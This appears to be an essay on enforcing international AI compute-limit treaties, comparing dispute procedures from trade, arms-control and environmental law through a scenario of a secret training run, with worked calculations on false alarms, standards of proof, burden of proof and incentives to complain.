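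They cite the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but those strikes left inspectors unable to account for Iran's uranium. An attack on a data centre could likewise leave inspectors unable to account for a trained model, because someone may have copied its files elsewhere beforehand.

### The price of leaving

The institute's draft tries to prevent states from leaving as easily as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol. A state may leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but during that year it must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, it is still subject to protective actions.

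Trade rules support this. Sales of AI chips between parties have a presumption of approval and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial, so a country that stays out loses access to new hardware. Sales of chip-making machines need the Council's consent even between parties, because a state could otherwise join, build its own chip industry and then withdraw.

The duty to give up chips has the same weakness as the rest of the treaty. A government determined to leave would probably refuse, leaving the others with sanctions or force. The drafters admit that North Korea accepted years of sanctions after leaving the nuclear treaty. They also mention stronger options, which they did not adopt. The United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's chips, or chips could need regular permission from several governments to keep working. Governments could also place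 important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. These options could take effect before anyone had to prove a breach, but each country would have to give a rival the power to disrupt its economy.

The drafters concede that the political will for their treaty did not exist in 2025 and suggest working toward the treaty in steps. Washington and Beijing would begin with joint declarations, then open secure lines between officials, exchange confidential reports once a year and announce large training runs in advance. They would test verification methods together before accepting limits. The dialogue of September 2026 fits the early steps. Nobody could enforce anything until the last step, so the earlier ones would depend on what each government chose to disclose.

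Some critics object that the treaty would help authoritarian governments by requiring them to monitor researchers and gather chips into supervised buildings. The drafters answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give a handful of people decisive power. They propose narrow legal powers, international checks and openness as safeguards. In a country without independent courts, those safeguards would depend largely on the foreign inspectors.

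### Certificates, audits and obedient machines

Other proposals try to avoid requiring one government to accuse another. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues suggested an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies, by checking whether their regulators meet agreed standards for overseeing AI. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling specialised chips to those countries. The model is based partly on civil aviation and the international body that sets standards against money laundering.

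Under this plan an audit replaces the complaint, and each country has to show that it qualifies for its certificate. Nobody needs to prove that a particular model did harm or that a particular run took place. The evidence would also be easier to get than evidence of a secret run, because a country's laws and its regulator's budget are mostly public. But a certificate based on such evidence would reveal little about a hidden site, and a government could regulate its companies well while exempting its army.

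An uncertified exporting country could challenge the trade ban at the World Trade Organization, arguing that the importing country had broken its trade promises. The importing country would normally have to prove that an exception covered the ban. The drafters of a certification treaty could reduce this risk by having members agree not to challenge each other's bans, but countries outside the treaty would keep their right to bring a case. Separately, few governments would ban goods from economies as large as the United States or China because an auditor had withdrawn a certificate.

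Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Their treaty would also set a computing threshold, but models above it would face compulsory oversight instead of a ban. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would supervise the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

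Here the inspectors start the case and the developer must disclose its records. But the pause depends on a judgement about risk, which experts dispute far more than a count of operations. The institutes would therefore have a harder task than the authorities under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, who would only have to establish that count. The advantage of judging risk is that harmless models could go ahead. The choice of auditor would matter too, because a safety institute that answers to its own government may hesitate to stop that government's leading company.

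The 2023 draft agreement for a global cap on computing power sets a strict limit, but its means of settling disputes are no stronger than those in the Council of Europe's convention.

In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose that states agree on treaties that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) would be designed to obey. An agent would refuse an instruction that broke the treaty, whoever gave it. If this worked, it would prevent some breaches that someone would otherwise have to detect, complain about and prove.

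Other parties would need to know that a government was using the AI agents it had promised to use, and had not kept an unrestricted copy for secret work. To check this, inspectors would have to find out what runs on which chips, which would take the same access they need to verify a training limit. The agents would also have to interpret the treaty, and governments that disagree about a clause might each build agents that follow their own reading. The parties would still need a court or a council to settle those disputes.

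## One suspected AI training run under each procedure

Governments that wanted a court or a council for an AI treaty could copy a procedure from trade, weapons, ozone or sanctions law, or use the one in the 2025 draft treaty. The case of the locked building would go very differently under each.

Suppose thirty states have agreed to limit training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP and to declare their large data centres. On 1 March, satellite monitoring flags an undeclared building on one party's territory. Nobody outside knows that 10,000 H100 chips in the building began a forbidden run that morning. At half their peak speed, the chips will pass the limit on 24 March. The table assumes that someone starts a case on 1 March and that the respondent uses all the time the rules allow.

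| Procedure | Who could start a case | What they would have to show | When something happens | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization | Any member | That the run broke the limit, with harm presumed | October, more than two and a half years later | Retaliation up to the complainant's loss |
| Chemical weapons | Any party | Grounds for concern | Inspectors enter by about 7 March | A report to the Executive Council |
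| Nuclear safeguards | The inspectorate | A specific doubt that the respondent fails to remove | Late April at the pace of the North Korean case, a year or more at the pace of the Iranian one | A report to the UN Security Council |
| Ozone | Any party, the secretariat or the respondent itself | Supporting information, with no fixed standard of proof | The committee has the papers by 1 September, and the parties decide later | Help, a caution or loss of treaty rights |
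| Snapback | Any participant in the deal | Only its belief that the breach is significant | 31 March | Old sanctions return |
| 2025 draft treaty | Any party or the Technical Body | Credible information | Inspectors enter within 24 hours of the Council's agreement | Surrender of chips, sanctions or force |

### Before and after 24 March

Only the chemical weapons procedure and the draft treaty could get inspectors into the building before the run ended. Under the chemical rules, the run would be about a quarter complete when they entered. But an operator with several days' warning can stop a run, copy the unfinished model to another site and erase the logs, whereas nerve agents leave traces in soil and on walls. The inspectors might find only 10,000 idle chips, which would at least prove that the respondent had broken its promise to declare them. The timetable is a guess, because no government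 has tested it. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* calls such a request "uncharted territory".

The draft treaty could be faster, since a complainant may request an inspection without waiting for the respondent's explanation. But these chips would pass the treaty's lower limit on 3 March, so inspectors would probably arrive too late to prevent a breach. If the building were in the United States or China, that government could also refuse consent.

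Under snapback, the complainant would not have to prove anything, but the sanctions would not take effect until a week after the run ended. Snapback also works only if there are old sanctions to restore. An AI treaty might provide them if governments had lifted export controls on AI chips in return for the respondent's promise to obey the limit. Restoring the controls would hurt the respondent later but would not stop a run on chips it already owned. Few governments could threaten the United States this way, because an American company, Nvidia, designs most AI chips.

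Under nuclear safeguards, it would matter less that the run had ended. The inspectorate would ask what the chips had been doing, and a respondent that refused to answer would give the Board grounds to report it. An American or Chinese veto in the Security Council could then prevent any penalty.

The ozone procedure would give the respondent until 1 June just to reply, and the committee could not enter the building without an invitation. The procedure would suit a government that had forgotten to declare the building or had no staff to supervise its companies. If the run were deliberate, the only strong response would be to suspend the respondent's trading rights, which could cut off its supply of chips.

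A respondent might also leave the treaty before the slower procedures finished. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends letting a state withdraw on four months' notice, partly because developers have built a frontier data centre in about that time. A respondent that gave notice on 1 March could leave by 1 July, two months before the ozone committee's deadline for receiving the papers. Finke expects that, unless governments can switch off each other's chips, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If so, a quick public finding of breach may deter more than a heavy penalty that comes after the respondent has left.

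### Why trade retaliation would be close to zero

Trade retaliation would be the slowest of these consequences and also the weakest, because it cannot exceed the complainant's continuing loss. If the model sits unused on the respondent's servers, there is no continuing loss, so no retaliation would be allowed.

If the respondent's company instead sold the model abroad, and the complainant's AI companies lost $10 million of exports a year as a result, the complainant could raise tariffs on $10 million of goods. If the respondent deleted the model a day before its deadline, even after a year or more of sales, the cap would fall back to zero. The amount does not depend in either case on the danger that led the parties to set the limit.

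Trade negotiators have faced a milder version of this problem. In a paper for talks on reforming the WTO's rules, Japan asked members to consider how retaliation can match the loss when the breach is a "mandatory law", which may break the rules before anyone has lost a sale. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this problem by copying the rule on banned export subsidies, which does not limit retaliation to the loss.

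### How often a flag is right

The procedures also differ in how much suspicion they require, which matters because a monitor can flag honest sites as well as cheats. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of 10,000 data centres, or 100, are cheating, and that a monitor catches 90 percent of the cheats but also flags 2 percent of the honest sites.

- The monitor flags 90 of the 100 cheats.
- It also flags 198 of the 9,900 honest sites.
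- Of the 288 flagged sites, 90 are cheating, which is 31 percent.

Most of the flagged sites are honest, even though the monitor rarely misjudges a site, because honest sites are so much more common than cheating ones. Suppose that inspectors visit all 288 flagged sites and look for something, such as erased logs, that they would find at 80 percent of cheating sites and 5 percent of honest ones. The finding is 16 times as likely at a cheating site as at an honest one. Inspectors would find it at 72 of the 90 cheating sites and about ten of the 198 honest ones, so a site with both a flag and this finding has an 88 percent chance of cheating.

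Lowering the limit brings smaller sites under monitoring, which produces more false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At the rates above, 1,325 sites would produce about 38 flags, 26 of them false, and 30,000 sites would produce 864 flags, 594 of them false. Monitoring all 5,427 data centres that Stanford counts in the United States would produce about 156 flags, far more than could be checked with the 20 challenge inspections a year in the draft treaty.

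The most serious objection to calculations of this kind is that nobody knows the real rates. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computer program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, so an average hit rate would be misleading for both large and small sites. Nobody was hiding those sites, but a government planning a forbidden run would try to avoid detection.

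The number of false alarms depends on what the monitor looks for. About 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a monitor that flagged every building with one would be wrong far more often than right. Electricity records could also cause false alarms, because cryptocurrency mines draw a heavy, steady load too, and officials have identified 137 of them in the United States.

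Small changes in these rates alter the result considerably. If the monitor flagged 10 percent of honest sites instead of 2 percent, a flagged site would have an 8 percent chance of being guilty, and the inspectors' finding would raise that to 59 percent. If the monitor still flagged 2 percent of honest sites but only one site in a thousand cheated, the figures would be 4 and 42 percent. The calculation assumes that the inspectors learn something new. If they only confirm that the building has the large cooling plant that caused the flag, the probability should stay at 31 percent.

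### When suspicion is enough

How sure a council should be before it acts depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the site is cheating. If the council acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C(miss). Acting is cheaper when

*p* × C(miss) > (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm),

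and solving for *p* gives

*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the council should act when guilt is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as harmful, a probability of guilt above 10 percent is enough.

A mistaken temporary shutdown costs fairly little. At $2 an hour for an H100, a price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, stopping 10,000 chips for ten days wastes $4.8 million. If a missed violation costs $50 million, an illustrative figure, a shutdown is justified when the probability of a violation exceeds 4.8 / 54.8, or about 9 percent. A flagged site's probability is 31 percent, well above that threshold.

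Confiscating the chips requires stronger evidence than a shutdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a 2025 price at which 10,000 H100s would cost about $312 million. By the time the council considers a penalty, the shutdown has already stopped the run, so the remaining harm from letting a violator go unpunished is that others may do the same. If that harm is also valued at $50 million, confiscation is justified only when the probability of a violation is above 312 / 362, or 86 percent. A flag alone falls far short of this threshold, but a flag and the inspectors' finding together just pass it. The council could therefore order a shutdown on suspicion in the first week of March and decide on a penalty months later, with better evidence.

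C(miss) should include only the harm that the action can still prevent, so the result of the formula also depends on timing. A shutdown on 10 March stops the run, but by 31 March it is too late to do so. Even a small loss to an innocent operator would then outweigh the benefit of the shutdown, unless the council expected another run.

A false alarm also does less harm if the operator can keep working. Scher and Thiergart suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips, for example by letting 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the building. The chips could then answer users' questions with existing models but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, although inspectors would need access to the chips. A suspected operator might accept such a limit much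 more readily than a shutdown.

Military strikes, at the other extreme, need a probability of violation close to certainty because they can kill people and cannot be reversed. If governments struck on a flag alone, about two strikes in three would hit a site that had obeyed the treaty. The draft treaty's "credible evidence" could mean a 31 percent or an 88 percent probability, and the government that wants to strike decides which.

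The formula does not determine how dangerous a forbidden run is. Someone who expects a miss to cost $50 billion gets a confiscation threshold of 0.6 percent. Since 1 percent of all sites cheat in this example, that person would take the chips from every data centre, flagged or not. Someone who thinks the runs are harmless would never act. Governments that disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about the standard of proof in each case unless they write the standard into the treaty.

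### Who should produce the evidence

In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (1997), the lawyer Bruce Hay and the economist Kathryn Spier treated the burden of proof as a way to save money on evidence. In their basic model, both sides know the facts, so a complainant with the burden pays for evidence only if the respondent is guilty, and a respondent with the burden pays only if it is innocent. A court that wants to keep costs down should give the burden to the complainant if the chance of guilt times the complainant's cost is lower than the chance of innocence times the respondent's cost, and to the respondent if it is higher.

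Suppose that proving a secret run from outside would take $20 million of intelligence work, while the respondent could open its records for $1 million. Before any flag, when 1 percent of sites cheat, the expected cost per site is $200,000 if complainants bear the burden of proof and $990,000 if respondents do, so complainants should bear it. After a flag, the chance of guilt is 31 percent, and the expected costs become $6.25 million and $690,000, respectively. The burden should then shift to the respondent, even though it is still probably innocent.

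Nuclear safeguards work in much the same way, because a state has to resolve only specific doubts. This rule would suit an AI treaty better than one that kept the burden of proof on the same side throughout.

Hay and Spier's basic model assumes that an innocent party can prove its innocence, but in this case it may be unable to. The weather service in the locked building might have kept no record of what its chips did in February, and outsiders could hardly find out. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports a warning from the research group Epoch AI that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much.

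AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about inspectors who work on site, question employees and examine the hardware. It compares starting an unapproved run in front of them to taking off from an airport without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison may well hold for a declared data centre with inspectors already in it, but at the locked building they would be trying to work out what had already happened.

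However, an innocent respondent can prove that its chips are off now. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the dependable last resort when other checks leave doubt. A treaty could therefore let a respondent either explain what its chips did or switch them off during the inquiry, and state that switching them off is not an admission of guilt. A guilty operator could also choose the shutdown, but that would stop its run.

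The burden should also cover only the flagged building, because no government could prove that none of the world's unaccounted-for AI chips are on its territory. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but about a million might remain unaccounted for.

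### Patrols, alarms and victims

Under each procedure so far, somebody has started a case on 1 March. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, describes two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress checks a sample of an agency's work for problems. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups the means to complain and acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress was sensible to prefer alarms, because patrols waste time on conduct that bothers nobody and still miss many problems, while other people supply much of the time and money that alarms require.

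Xinyuan Dai argued in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (2002) that how governments monitor a treaty depends on whether a breach has victims who can easily detect it, and on whether the victims' governments share their interests. An exporter that meets an illegal tariff knows about it at once, and its government usually wants the tariff removed, so trade treaties can rely on complaints. Where victims cannot detect a breach, governments have more need for a central body to monitor compliance.

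A secret training run has no victims who would notice it in time. The nearest substitutes for victims are the engineers who work on the run and rival companies that obey the limit and wonder how a competitor's model became so good. A rival can see only the models its competitor releases. An engineer may know everything, but if the government is behind the run, a complaint at home would go to the people who ordered it. An AI treaty would therefore need to rely mainly on inspectors and automatic reports, with complaints as a supplement.

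### Why fifty governments might say nothing

Governments that learn of a run through satellites or spies may still keep quiet. Let *B* be the total benefit to all the parties if a complaint succeeds, *s* one state's share of it, *q* the chance of success and *c* the cost to the state that complains. The cost includes angering the respondent and revealing intelligence sources. A state that thinks only of its own interest will complain if

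*s* × *B* × *q* > *c*.

Suppose a treaty has 50 equal members, and stopping a breach is worth $500 million to them in total. A complaint costs $5 million and has a 20 percent chance of success. Each state's share of the benefit is $10 million, so the expected benefit to a state that complains is $2 million. That is less than the cost, so no state files a complaint, even though the expected benefit to all 50 states together is $100 million, twenty times the cost.

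Suppose that one state has 30 percent of the total benefit, because it has more to lose from a dangerous model. It can expect to gain $30 million and will complain alone, while the other 49 benefit for free. If that state built the secret data centre, the others can expect only about $1.4 million each and will not complain. The United States and China would be the most likely to have such a stake in an AI treaty. They might watch each other closely, but smaller parties would have little reason to accuse either. If both were cheating, neither might want to complain first.

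Treaty rules can change this calculation. If the inspectorate shares data that raise the chance of success from 20 to 60 percent, each of the 50 equal states can expect $6 million and has a reason to file. Without those data, three states that split the cost would each pay about $1.7 million for an expected gain of $2 million. The treaty should expressly allow joint complaints, to avoid the argument that stalled the Kyoto committee. States wouldn't need to make the calculation if the inspectorate could start cases itself and its officials feared the respondent less than governments do.

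A rival could also file a complaint to steal secrets. Suppose an inspection would give it $10 million worth of knowledge about the respondent's chips and methods. The rival would then gain $5 million by filing a complaint it knew to be false. To deter it, the treaty would need a penalty averaging more than $5 million, allowing for the chance that nobody can prove bad faith. Charging the rival for the inspection, as the chemical convention allows, might not be enough.

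The penalty must not apply to complainants that are merely wrong. At the rates used above, 69 of every 100 inspections that followed a flag would be of compliant sites, and fining the complainant each time would deter states from filing the complaints that the treaty depends on.

It is safer to limit what inspectors can learn. Baker and colleagues propose tests that ideally reveal only whether a site complied. If the answer is unclear, the tests could release more detail, although Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes might reveal an algorithm. People would then examine the records, starting with the respondent's own employees who already have access. Foreign inspectors would read the code only as a last resort. A false accusation would then usually reveal very little to the accuser, so the penalty for making one could be smaller.
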